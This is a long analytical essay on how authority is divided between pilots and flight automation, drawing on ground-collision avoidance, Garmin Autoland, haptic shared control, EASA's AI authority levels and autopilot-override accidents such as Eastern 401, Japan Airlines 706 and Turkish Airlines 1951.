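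The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes it to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, who was announcing a sale to Israel. The count may be too low, because Lockheed Martin published the same figures on a web page that still describes the system's 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a future event. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in this kind of crash.

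The manufacturer has an interest in the count, but some of the cases leave little doubt. Popular Science described two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. One of their aircraft recovered automatically from about 2,600 feet. An unconscious pilot has no competing plan, so p_P is close to 1 and the machine should take control even if it is not very reliable. The US Navy will also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

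The F-16's record does not transfer directly to airliners. An airliner cannot pull 5 g, so its system would have to act earlier, when a conscious crew might still be about to respond, and this would raise p_M. A needless pull-up could also injure passengers who are not wearing seat belts, which would raise L_M.

### Airbus's automatic traffic-avoidance manoeuvre

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are at risk of colliding, their systems coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Crews traditionally disconnected the autopilot and followed the instruction by hand, and some reacted late or pulled much harder than they needed to.

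Airbus introduced an automatic version on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on when the instruction comes, it stays on and flies the aircraft at the required rate of climb or descent. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director only shows how to follow the instruction.

Airbus's system starts the manoeuvre without waiting for the crew, but the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and fly a different one. Comparing the possible losses supports at least the automatic start. The manoeuvres for the two aircraft are coordinated in opposite directions, so a pilot who improvises may steer into the other aircraft's escape path, while a needless climb or descent of a few hundred feet usually does little harm.

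### Garmin Autoland and a conscious crew

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly, chooses an airport, lands there and stops the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself. The US authorities first certified it in May 2020.

Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, the cabin lost pressure while the aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet. An automatic emergency descent began, and Autoland then engaged by itself. It flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver, announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio on the way, and landed safely.

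Neither pilot was incapacitated. Both had put on their oxygen masks, and they decided to leave Autoland on. In a statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, blamed the incorrect reports on the system's automated messages. It said the crew wanted to "minimize additional variables" in an unpredictable emergency. In AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator described the decision as a conservative judgement.

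In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, the system correctly detected a dangerous situation but failed to detect that the crew were already responding to it. Inagaki and Sheridan thought this sort of error would be rare in braking, because a car can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the pedal. Cabin pressure is a much poorer guide to whether a pilot is awake. The crew and Autoland were not in conflict over authority, because the crew wanted to land and could have cancelled Autoland at any time.

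The mistake matters because Garmin assumed in its safety case that nobody on board could fly. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight without a working pilot has very little chance of ending well. On that assumption, almost any reasonably dependable machine is an improvement, and regulators accepted lower reliability than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems. With two capable pilots on board, p_P is far smaller, and the same machine may no longer pass the test.

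Garmin had also designed the controls for frightened passengers. The touchscreen keeps them away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. This design hindered a working crew. A pilot on the King Air said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the channel added that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The system also cannot abandon a landing and go around, a limitation the flight manual supplement does not mention. The supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation, although a captain may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

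Straub said Garmin was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, knew of only one real activation. One success is very little evidence of how often Autoland would fail. The Air Current observed that if Autoland had failed near Denver, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for using it, whether or not anyone had given them the information they needed to supervise it.

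## The view that authority should be shared and made perceptible

David Woods, Nadine Sarter, Erik Hollnagel and other researchers in cognitive systems engineering, which studies how people and machines do mental work together, think designers should make conflicts between pilot and automation rare, and obvious to the crew when they do occur. In their view, coordination has already failed by the time a pilot is pushing the elevator one way and a computer is trimming the stabilizer the other. Rules about who should win at that point, whether by disconnecting first, letting force prevail or letting the machine refuse, can only limit the damage.

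### Joint cognitive systems

Hollnagel and Woods set out the approach in a 1983 paper, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, and developed it in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. A joint cognitive system is the set of people and machines that together carry out a task, such as flying an approach to a runway. The analyst treats the system as one unit and asks how well it keeps control of the situation, rather than whether the pilot followed the manual and the autopilot met its specification.

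The 1983 paper pointed out that operators work from a mental model of the machine, and that designers build a model of the operator into the machine. At Nagoya, neither model was accurate. Airbus had provided the override for a pilot fighting a faulty autopilot, while the first officer seems to have expected that pushing the control column would simply lower the nose.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, applied this thinking to airliners. Both had served on the FAA team that studied flight-deck interfaces in 1996. They used "going sour" for accidents in which a minor, recoverable event grows into a disaster through a series of small misunderstandings between crew and automation. In their view, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots' understanding of it has gaps, and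 feedback is weak, three conditions that the Nagoya crew faced together.

They drew on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots, trainers and designers. They found that such breakdowns happened occasionally in service, mostly without consequences. One of their tests for a going-sour accident is whether reviewers later wonder why nobody put the available data together. That test is too loose, because reviewers could ask the same question in hindsight about almost any accident.

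### Making effort and conflict visible

An autopilot can compensate for a growing problem without giving the crew any sign of it. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, the autopilot may hold the wings level until it reaches the limit of its control. The crew then has to take over without warning, when the aircraft is already hard to handle. Woods and Sarter called this a bumpy transfer of control. A human copilot would probably mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold, or the captain would notice the copilot's effort.

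They wanted displays and warnings to show when automation is having difficulty, when it is nearing the end of its range, and when two controllers are competing for the same surface. The last case is close to what happened at Nagoya, except that the two controllers there were moving different surfaces, the elevator and the stabilizer.

They did not want a sound every time the stabilizer moves, because they thought it would give crews too much information. They disagreed with the NTSB, which had recommended such an alert, and were closer to the British officials who had found the A300-600's "whooler" excessive. A signal that sounded only when the elevator and stabilizer opposed each other might have satisfied everyone. It would stay silent in the flare of an automatic landing, when both surfaces normally act to raise the nose. At Nagoya it could have sounded almost at once, because the elevators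 were already nose-down when the stabilizer started to move nose-up.

But even that would be a simple alarm, and Woods and Sarter distrusted simple alarms because designers often set the threshold too early or too late. They preferred feedback that builds up in stages. They also thought minor changes to the mode display would achieve little, and asked for displays that show what the automation will do next. Their model was the moving map, which shows a pilot at a glance where the aircraft is heading. They admitted that an equivalent for climbs and descents is much harder to design.

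### Giving the automation direction

Knowing what the autopilot is doing is of limited use to a pilot who can only respond by switching it off. Woods and Sarter criticised designs that offer only fully automatic or fully manual control, because a pilot who takes over in a deteriorating situation loses the machine's help when it would be most useful. They wanted pilots to be able to correct part of what the automation was doing and leave the rest to it.

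The Moscow crew of 1991 pushed the control column because they wanted a gentler climb. A designer following Woods and Sarter might have made the autopilot treat a steady push as a request for a gentler climb, instead of trimming against it.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) turns these ideas into a checklist of 14 heuristics for designers. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo drew the heuristics from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, of eight and 13 people. One heuristic is to use the least assertive technology that will do the job. Another is to defer to people, which shows that supporters of shared authority are not neutral about who should win a conflict. The practitioners' feedback is evidence that designers can use the list, but not that aircraft designed with it would have fewer accidents.

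### Haptic shared control

The most literal way to share authority is to have the pilot and the automation act on the same stick. In haptic shared control, the pilot and a motor driven by the automation both apply force to the stick, and the resulting stick position commands the aircraft. The pilot can feel the motor's force. David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer described the principle in their 2012 paper *Haptic Shared Control*, mostly with cars in mind.

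A simple model treats the hand and the motor as two springs pulling the stick towards different positions. Let x be the stick's position, x_p the position the pilot is aiming for and x_a the position the automation commands. K_p is how stiffly the pilot holds the stick, and K_a is the stiffness the computer gives the motor. The forces are then

pilot's force = K_p(x_p − x)

motor's force = K_a(x_a − x)

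Leaving out the stick's own centring spring, the stick comes to rest where the two forces cancel:

x = (K_p x_p + K_a x_a) / (K_p + K_a)

The position is a weighted average in which the automation's share of the weight is K_a / (K_p + K_a). For example, the pilot might be aiming for 6° forward while the automation is commanding 6° back.

| K_p (newtons per degree) | K_a (newtons per degree) | Automation's share | Stick position | Force on the pilot's hand |
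|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 2° forward | 8 newtons |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | Centred | 12 newtons |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 2° back | 16 newtons |
| 8 | 4 | 33% | 2° forward | 32 newtons |

In the first three rows the computer takes over gradually by raising K_a, for instance as the aircraft gets closer to a stall. In the last row the pilot takes authority back by gripping harder, without pressing a button. The model also shows why a sudden disconnection can jolt the aircraft. If K_a drops to zero in the third row and the pilot doesn't relax, the stick jumps 8° forward. Reducing K_a gradually would spread that movement over a couple of seconds.

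The Nagoya first officer also felt a force through the column, but it reflected only his conflict with the autopilot over the elevator, not the movement of the stabilizer. Haptic sharing can work only if everything the automation does in pitch passes through the stick or can at least be felt there.

NASA's Langley Research Center worked on a haptic system for aircraft based on the comparison with a horse and rider. A rider can hold the reins tightly or loosely, and feels through them what the horse is about to do. In their 2012 paper *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, Paul Schutte, Kenneth Goodrich and Ralph Williams reported a trial comparing manual control, full automation and a simplified version of the haptic system. Twenty-four instrument-rated pilots planned and flew four flights in a desktop simulator, while the researchers measured situation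 awareness, workload, performance on a secondary task and the time pilots took to recognise automation failures. The haptic system was significantly better on a number of measures, and the remaining differences also favoured it.

This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own concept in a simple simulator and a fictitious airspace. The test provides little evidence about what happens when a pilot and an autopilot have opposite goals at 1,000 feet.

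*Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, a 2015 paper by Sebastiaan Petermeijer, Abbink and Joost de Winter, gives a better idea of the drawbacks. In their experiment, 32 people drove a simulator with no steering guidance, with two kinds of guidance that acted only when the car was more than half a metre off the centre of the lane, and with two strengths of continuous guidance. All four guidance systems prevented errors of more than 0.7 metres, and continuous guidance kept the car closest to the centre. But switching continuous guidance off without warning briefly affected the drivers' steering. Continuous guidance also made the drivers' own steering force more variable, which the researchers took as a sign that drivers and guidance were sometimes in conflict.

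### Detecting a conflict by computer

A pilot can feel a disagreement with the autopilot through the stick even if no one has identified it, but a computer has to recognise the conflict before it can give a warning or an explanation. A group in Toulouse that includes Frédéric Dehais, Catherine Tessier and Sergio Pizziol has worked on how a computer could recognise these conflicts.

One of their tools is the Petri net, a diagram of states and events. Tokens mark which states currently hold, and an event can happen only if every state it depends on has a token. If no event can happen, the net is deadlocked. Their 2012 paper *What the Heck Is It Doing?* models the pilot and autopilot as two agents. When the autopilot changes state and the pilot's understanding does not, the events that require the two to match can no longer happen, and the conflict appears as a deadlock. Engineers can search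 for such deadlocks before the aircraft flies.

The same method can be applied to Nagoya by listing what the crew could do about the autopilots and what each action depended on.

| Crew action | What it depended on | Available in go-around mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Push the column to disconnect the autopilots | Autopilots not in landing or go-around mode | No |
| Relieve the force with the trim switch | Autopilots off | No |
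| Press the landing-mode button | Go-around mode not engaged | No |
| Select a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode | Both selections made | Yes |
| Turn the trim wheel by hand | Nothing further | Yes |
| Press the disconnect button | Nothing further | Yes |

The last three actions would have worked, so the deadlock was not complete. But the crew pushed the column, used the trim switch and apparently pressed the landing-mode button, none of which could end it. An engineer who drew this table in the 1980s would have seen that the most natural responses to an unwanted climb all failed in the same mode. Nagoya also fits the Toulouse researchers' usual pattern less well because the captain read the mode correctly and said it aloud, although the movement of the trim stayed hidden.

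A computer could also detect conflicts during flight by comparing the crew's goals with the autopilot's. A minimal test would detect a pitch conflict when the autopilot is on, the crew is moving the elevators, and the two goals cannot both be met. At Nagoya, this test would have detected a conflict as soon as the autopilots engaged, 39 seconds before the automatic thrust increase.

This test would have cleared the warning when the first officer disconnected the autopilots, even though the aircraft was still badly out of trim. Comparing predicted states works better here. At 11:14:31 the stabilizer was at 9.5° and moving at nearly half a degree per second, so a computer could have predicted that it would reach its 13° limit in seven or eight seconds. After the disconnection, the same kind of prediction would have shown that a large increase in thrust could use up the remaining elevator.

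Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais tested their Petri net method with pilots in a 2014 paper, *Petri Net-Based Modelling of Human–Automation Conflicts in Aviation*. They analysed an autopilot of their own design, found three potential conflicts and put them into a simulated flight for ten general aviation pilots. Eight pilots missed the first conflict, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten detected the second, but three handled it wrongly. All ten also noticed the third, but only one claimed to understand what the autopilot was doing. The predicted conflicts did trouble pilots, but the trial included no others, so it could not show how many the model might have missed.

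Dehais and four colleagues then built a real-time detector, which they described in 2015 in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*. It detected mode changes that the crew had not asked for and displayed a message explaining the autopilot's behavior. They tested it with seven people, each facing three conflicts, and judged it effective. Such a small test can show that the idea can work, but not how often the detector would fail or give a false warning.

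All these methods require someone to model the relevant behavior in advance. An autopilot's mode logic is finite, and an engineer can search it thoroughly. But the designers did not foresee the Bilbao accident, and a conflict detector written by them would probably have missed that situation too.

### Responsibility, unexplained forces and time

If the stick position is an average of two commands, neither the pilot nor the designer has chosen it. A captain could reasonably object to being held responsible for a landing that was one-third under the computer's control. Woods and Sarter objected to dividing the blame between human error and excessive automation, since they saw accidents as failures of the whole system. That view is sensible for someone redesigning a cockpit, but it does not help a captain or a court determine who is responsible.

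Engineers give the more practical reply that they can record both forces, so investigators could work out what each side contributed. They can also cap the motor's force, so that a determined pilot always prevails and clearly remains in command. With a cap of 20 newtons, for example, the pilot in the last row of the table would get the stick to 3.5° forward instead of 2°, and could go further by pushing harder. This reply works, but the cap decides who wins, so supporters of sharing have to settle that question after all.

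The pilot may also fight a force without knowing its cause, as the Nagoya first officer did. A heavy column can mean that the aircraft is out of trim, the autopilot is on, or something has jammed. Haptic feedback shows the pilot that there is a disagreement and its direction, but not its cause. Supporters would therefore combine the force with a message like those in the Toulouse demonstrator. The message would have to be very short, because a pilot pushing with both arms is unlikely to read much.

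The hardest objection to answer is that crews may not have time to share authority with the autopilot, and much of the support for it comes from Woods and Sarter themselves. Their "escalation principle" is that a situation demands more monitoring and communication as it gets worse or moves faster. Any extra work the automation creates therefore falls on the crew when it is busiest. They also found that pilots often persisted too long with a mode that was not doing what they wanted instead of changing to a more direct method. A more directable autopilot could make this worse by giving the crew more things to try.

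Supporters of shared authority reply that most of the coordination should happen before the crisis, and that the rest should need almost no thought. Jalaeian and colleagues observe that people who must respond quickly need to be able to detect a pattern even more quickly. A force that pilots feel in their hands can meet that requirement better than a label on a screen. The crew at Nagoya also had more time than the end of the flight suggests, because the conflict lasted half a minute before the autopilots disengaged. The crew at Bilbao had no time to coordinate, and in that situation only a priority fixed in advance can help, whether it favours the pilots or the automation.

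### Authority in Europe's guidance on AI

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, classifies each system that learns from data by how much authority its user keeps. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. This definition doesn't cover whether a decision takes effect on the aircraft.

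| Level | Role of the system | Person's authority | Person's power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Supplies information or supports a decision | Full | The person makes the decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | Over every decision and action |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and can reallocate tasks with the person | Partial | Over every action |
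| 3A, safeguarded | Decides and acts while the person oversees it | Limited, upon alerting | Only where safety or security requires it |
| 3B, non-supervised | Operates without a person | Not applicable | None |

A system that decides to continue an automatic landing is at Level 2A if the pilot can still choose to go around. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual copilot that shares goals with the pilot and discusses them in ordinary language. At Level 3A, an operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end one drone's flight after an alert. The second issue gives detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2.

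Conventional autopilots fall outside this scheme, but the Nagoya aircraft is a useful test of it. Its pilots could switch the autopilots off at any time, so they nominally had the full authority of Level 2A. EASA also expects the person at that level to be able to monitor the system actively and cross-check its decisions. The A300-600 would have done badly on this requirement, and being able to intervene is of little use to pilots who do not know they need to.

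EASA also states that a task may belong to the person or to the system, but not to both at the same time. This rule is hard to reconcile with haptic shared control, in which both act on one stick. It also does not rule out conflict. In one of EASA's examples of collaboration, the system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. Because thrust also affects pitch, the two could keep to their own tasks and still work against each other, as happened at Nagoya when the automatic thrust increase began.

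On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation was meant partly to prepare requirements for teams of people and AI. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority, and that a second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

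The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to this part of the approach. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argued that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this position would exclude Level 2B and all higher levels.

EASA has since moved further in the direction the pilots dislike. On 3 June 2026 it issued a proposed third version of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the person may be "remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed the 2025 proposal and the new draft, but no second proposal. It also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is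 not enough, and asked authorities to check whether the role expected of that person is realistic in abnormal operations.

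## Whether force on the controls shows what the crew wants

A flight computer can measure how hard a pilot pushes on the column, for how long and in which direction, but designers have to guess the reason in advance. People who think the pilot's force should prevail treat a push as a command, while those who want the crew to disconnect the autopilot first treat it as a mistake and note that it could also be an accident. At Helsinki and Moscow, the pilots were trying to soften what the autopilot was doing.

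### Eastern 401 and the loss of altitude hold

On 29 December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, broke off a landing at Miami because a green light had not come on to confirm that the nose wheel was down. They climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot while they worked on the light. Six minutes later the aircraft flew into the Everglades. Of the 176 people on board, 99 died in the crash and two more died later of their injuries.

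The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes the autopilot as a new kind. In its basic mode, control wheel steering, it held the aircraft's pitch steady, and a pilot could change the pitch by pressing lightly on the control wheel. The crew could add altitude hold to this mode. A push or pull of 15 pounds (7 kilograms) on the wheel then cancelled altitude hold but left the autopilot on, so no disconnect warning sounded. Normally, the only signs were that a panel light below the windscreen went out and "ALT" disappeared from both pilots' displays.

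The flight recorder shows a slight downward jolt (0.04 g) 288 seconds before impact, as the captain was telling the second officer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB thought the captain might have pressed on the control wheel as he turned to speak, though it could not prove this. Nobody on the flight deck seems to have wanted to descend.

The aircraft's two pitch computers also had different thresholds. Computer A, on the captain's side, released altitude hold at 15 pounds of force, and computer B, on the first officer's side, at 20. What the displays showed therefore depended on which autopilot was on and how hard the captain pushed.

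| Autopilot in use | Force that ended altitude hold | Captain's display | First officer's display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Between 15 and 20 pounds | "ALT" disappears | "ALT" stays on, wrongly |
| A or B | More than 20 pounds | "ALT" disappears | "ALT" disappears |

Investigators could not determine which autopilot was on. Pilots testified that the first officer would probably have chosen B. Both displays would then have been correct, so the NTSB did not consider the mismatch critical. That conclusion depends on an assumption about usual practice. Five months earlier, Lockheed had offered airlines an optional modification that lowered the 20-pound threshold to 15 pounds. This change would have prevented the false display but made an accidental release easier with autopilot B.

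The real descent began 160 seconds before impact, when thrust was reduced, probably because a pilot was correcting the airspeed. With altitude hold off, the reduction made the aircraft descend. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet low, and nobody mentioned it. According to an accident letter in the FAA's files, the amber light that should have flashed with the chime did not work below 2,500 feet on Eastern's aircraft. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

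The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor their instruments. It also found that the crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's pitch in the basic mode. Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in that mode, so they had had little chance to learn this.

If the captain did lean on the wheel, the autopilot responded to an accidental push as it would to a deliberate one. A higher force threshold might have prevented that. A complete disconnection with a loud warning might also have been safer than the quiet change of mode that the designers chose for a light push.

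Raising the force needed to disconnect the autopilot does not screen out every accidental input. On 29 June 1994 the first officer's seat on an MD-11 moved unexpectedly and shifted the control column. The autopilot disconnected, and the violent upset that followed injured people on board, according to a summary of the NTSB's *In-flight upset due to unexpected seat movement, McDonnell Douglas MD-11* (1994).

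### American Airlines 107, 13 July 1996

Two years later, the captain of another MD-11 pulled on the column deliberately. American Airlines flight 107 was descending to 24,000 feet on its way to New York when the captain began to doubt that the autopilot would level off in time. He told the first officer to slow the descent, and the first officer turned a thumbwheel on the autopilot panel seven times. Each turn interrupted the automatic level-off, which could not restart until the wheel had been still for two seconds.

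McDonnell Douglas had also limited the level-off to 0.2 g, so it took a lot of height. Levelling off from a descent at speed w with an upward acceleration of a takes a height of w²/2a. At an illustrative 5,000 feet a minute and 0.2 g, that is about 540 feet, and each two-second pause uses up another 170. The crew were trying to help, but they had used up the height that the autopilot needed to level off.

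The captain then pulled on the column and pressed the disconnect button while still pulling. He wanted to level off at 24,000 feet, as the autopilot was set to do, but he wanted to get there faster.

*Aviation Accident Summary NYC96LA148*, which reproduces the official findings, explains why the aircraft jolted when the captain disconnected the autopilot while pulling on the controls. The autopilot drove one of the four elevator sections directly, and a mechanical linkage moved the other three. The captain's pull raised those three further than the autopilot's section. When he disconnected the autopilot, its section moved into line with the others and the resistance he had been pulling against disappeared, so the same effort moved the elevators further. McDonnell Douglas staff told investigators that a pilot in this position would find the extra movement extremely difficult to avoid.

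The load reached 2.28 g. A passenger in a rear lavatory broke an ankle, and another passenger and two flight attendants had minor injuries. The disconnect-first rule requires pilots to press the button before they pull, but the captain pressed it only after he had started to pull. Investigators blamed his decisions, the crew's lack of understanding and the manufacturer's inadequate information. The manual told pilots not to overpower the autopilot, but only under a heading about severe turbulence and heavy rain, and Flight 107 was in smooth air.

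### Japan Airlines 706, 8 June 1997

Japan Airlines flight 706, also an MD-11, was descending quickly towards Nagoya with 180 people on board. The captain had set a speed of 350 knots, 15 below the maximum operating speed. With the engines at idle, the autopilot was controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose. Then the tailwind dropped suddenly, which raised the airspeed.

The table follows the analysis in the Japanese investigators' report, which the Japan Transport Safety Board now publishes.

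| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:48:15 | Speed passes 350 knots, and force on the captain's column starts to rise |
| 19:48:21 | Speed brakes begin to extend |
| 19:48:24 | Speed reaches 366 knots, one above the maximum |
| 19:48:25 | Recorded column force reaches 25 pounds, the most the recorder can register |
| 19:48:26 | Autopilot goes off; pitch rises to 7.4° and the load to 2.8 g |
| 19:48:28 | Load falls to −0.5 g |
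| 19:48:41 | The crew has an autopilot back on, and the motion begins to die away |

The investigators concluded that the captain had pulled the column to slow the aircraft. The autopilot was controlling towards the same speed, 350 knots, but in that mode it could change the load by only 0.07 g, a limit that McDonnell Douglas had chosen partly for passengers' comfort. It also used a filtered airspeed that lagged behind the real one. To stay within the load limit, it moved its elevator section nose-down while the captain pulled nose-up.

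A monitor disconnected the autopilot when its elevator section was too far from the commanded position. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), the captain was by then pulling with about 50 pounds (23 kilograms) of force. As on the American flight, the elevators then moved further in the direction of the pull. They had also been holding the nose down against the effect of the speed brakes, and they stopped doing so.

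The nose rose and fell five times in 15 seconds. The captain's corrections probably prolonged the motion, because a pilot takes about 0.2 seconds to react, the elevators take another 0.2 to start moving back, and the pitch takes about 1.5 to respond. These delays add up to 1.9 seconds, more than half of each three-second cycle, so a push to lower the nose could take effect when the nose was already falling. The effective response was to relax the grip or let go.

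Four people were seriously injured and eight slightly. One flight attendant died of her injuries in February 1999. Most of the serious injuries happened in the rear galley, where the investigators estimated loads between −0.8 and 3.2 g.

The captain had previously qualified on the DC-8 and the Boeing 747. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *航空事故調査報告書* (1999) explains that DC-8 pilots could use the column to make up for a weak autopilot. Japan Airlines' training guide for the 747 said that a pilot's input could override the autopilot. McDonnell Douglas wanted MD-11 pilots always to press the disconnect button first, and had provided disconnection by force only as a backup, in case the autopilot ran away or the button failed. The captain told investigators that he did not know how much force would disconnect the autopilot, so he could not have been choosing to disconnect it by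 applying that much force.

### The recommendations after the two upsets

In May 1999 the NTSB declared the MD-11 autopilot design "not acceptable" because a pilot's force on the controls could lead to an upset. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration to have the design changed, to review the autopilots of all other airliners, and to require that new ones prevent such upsets. It also wanted simulator training and clearer warnings in the manuals. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, had already told pilots in a general section of the manual never to apply force to the controls with the autopilot on. But many airlines used their own manuals, which might not include the warning.

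The Federal Register lists the 1996 upset and the recommendation on new autopilots among the reasons for the override rule of 2006.

The Japanese investigators also asked for a redesign. If that proved too difficult, they wanted Boeing to consider an alert for pilots who were overriding the autopilot by mistake. Designers would then have to guess less about what the pilot wanted, because the pilot could respond to the alert by letting go of the controls if the override was a mistake, or by pressing the disconnect button if it was deliberate.

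### Whether the Japanese captain pulled

The captain denied applying any force against the autopilot. ALPA Japan, an association of pilots' unions, supported him. Its technical team pointed out in the *Japan Airlines 706 Accident Investigation Report* that the recorded column force was only about 10 pounds until 19:48:24, apart from a momentary reading of 21 pounds.

ALPA Japan argued in *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014) that the nose had begun to rise abruptly about three seconds before the autopilot disconnected, so the disconnection could not have caused the rise. To disconnect the autopilot by force, a pilot had to apply 50 pounds for more than a second, which would have been very hard with the left hand alone while the right was on the speed-brake lever. The union suspected that disturbed air had overloaded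 the flight control computer, which briefly stopped correcting for the speed brakes' tendency to raise the nose. When the union extended the speed brakes in a simulator with the autopilot and the stability system off, the initial pitch-up was almost the same.

The official account fits the last second better. The union's low force figures end at 19:48:24, just before the recorded force reached the recorder's 25-pound limit and the column moved back. Tests of both flight control computers and the elevator actuator found no fault. But because of the 25-pound limit, nobody can confirm from the recording that the force reached 50 pounds.

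A later incident on the same aircraft supports the union's case. A witness at the captain's trial said that on 8 March 1998, just after the crew switched from one autopilot to the other at 41,000 feet, the autopilot disconnected and the nose rose. Nobody reported an override. According to the transcript published by ALPA Japan, maintenance records showed that the same monitor had tripped and that staff had replaced a flight control computer. The monitor could apparently trip without a pilot forcing the controls, so its tripping in 1997 did not prove that the captain had pulled on them.

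Prosecutors in Nagoya charged the captain of Japan Airlines Flight 706 with professional negligence causing death and injury. They relied entirely on the official report, according to ALPA Japan's *日本航空 706 便(MD-11 型機)事故*, and the investigators' secretariat had sent that report to the airport police three days before publishing it. The Nagoya District Court acquitted him in 2004 because he could not have foreseen the accident. The Nagoya High Court upheld the acquittal in 2007 after considering further technical material. The District Court's reasoning did not require it to accept the union's view of the cause.

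### Turkish Airlines 1951 and the thrust levers

The same question arises when a pilot has a hand on the thrust levers. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty radio altimeter indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level. The autothrottle went into the mode that closes the throttles for touchdown. The crew did not notice the speed falling until the stall warning sounded at about 460 feet.

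The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward at once. The captain then took control, and the Dutch Safety Board presumed that this interrupted the push. The autothrottle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. The crew then disconnected it but did not immediately add thrust. By the time the levers went fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

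There is little doubt about what the first officer wanted, but the autothrottle was overridden only while someone was holding the levers, and it resumed control when the push ended.

Current US guidance still allows autothrust to stay engaged during an override if this is safe. Autothrust may instead disconnect, but then the Federal Aviation Administration expects the manufacturer to prevent accidental disconnections and alert the crew when it does disconnect. Letting it stay on is practical because pilots may move the levers only briefly, for example to get a little more thrust in a gust, and want automatic speed control back afterwards. If each movement disconnected autothrust, a crew could easily believe that it was still controlling their speed. The rules also require only a caution when autothrust disconnects, which is less urgent than the warning required for the autopilot.

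This argument depends on autothrust returning to a sensible setting when the pilot lets go. At Amsterdam, it returned to idle when the aircraft was about to stall. Autothrust could be designed to stay engaged after small corrections, but to hold the pilot's setting and sound an alert if the pilot adds thrust during a stall warning.

### The threshold trade-off

The designer's main choice for the autopilot is the force at which it disconnects. If the pilot's force grows by r pounds a second and the autopilot disconnects at F pounds, the conflict lasts F/r seconds. If the pilot needs G pounds to change the load factor by 1 g in manual flight, and keeps applying F pounds after the autopilot disconnects, the load factor changes by roughly F/G.

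In the table, r is 5 pounds a second and G is 30 pounds per g. The trim column shows how far the stabilizer would travel if it moved against the pilot's input at 0.4° a second, about the rate at Nagoya. The numbers are illustrative.

| Threshold | Length of conflict | Unwanted trim | Jolt on disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pounds | 3 seconds | 1.2° | 0.5 g |
| 25 pounds | 5 seconds | 2.0° | 0.8 g |
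| 50 pounds | 10 seconds | 4.0° | 1.7 g |

A low threshold looks best in the table only because the table leaves out accidental force on the controls. If pilots accidentally applied 15 pounds on one flight in 1,000, and missed one in 100 of the resulting disconnections, a million flights would include ten on which nobody realized that the aircraft was flying without a pilot or autopilot in control. A low threshold can also lead to a jolt, because a sudden shove, such as one from a moving seat, may go far beyond the threshold before anyone can react. A startled pilot may then overcorrect.

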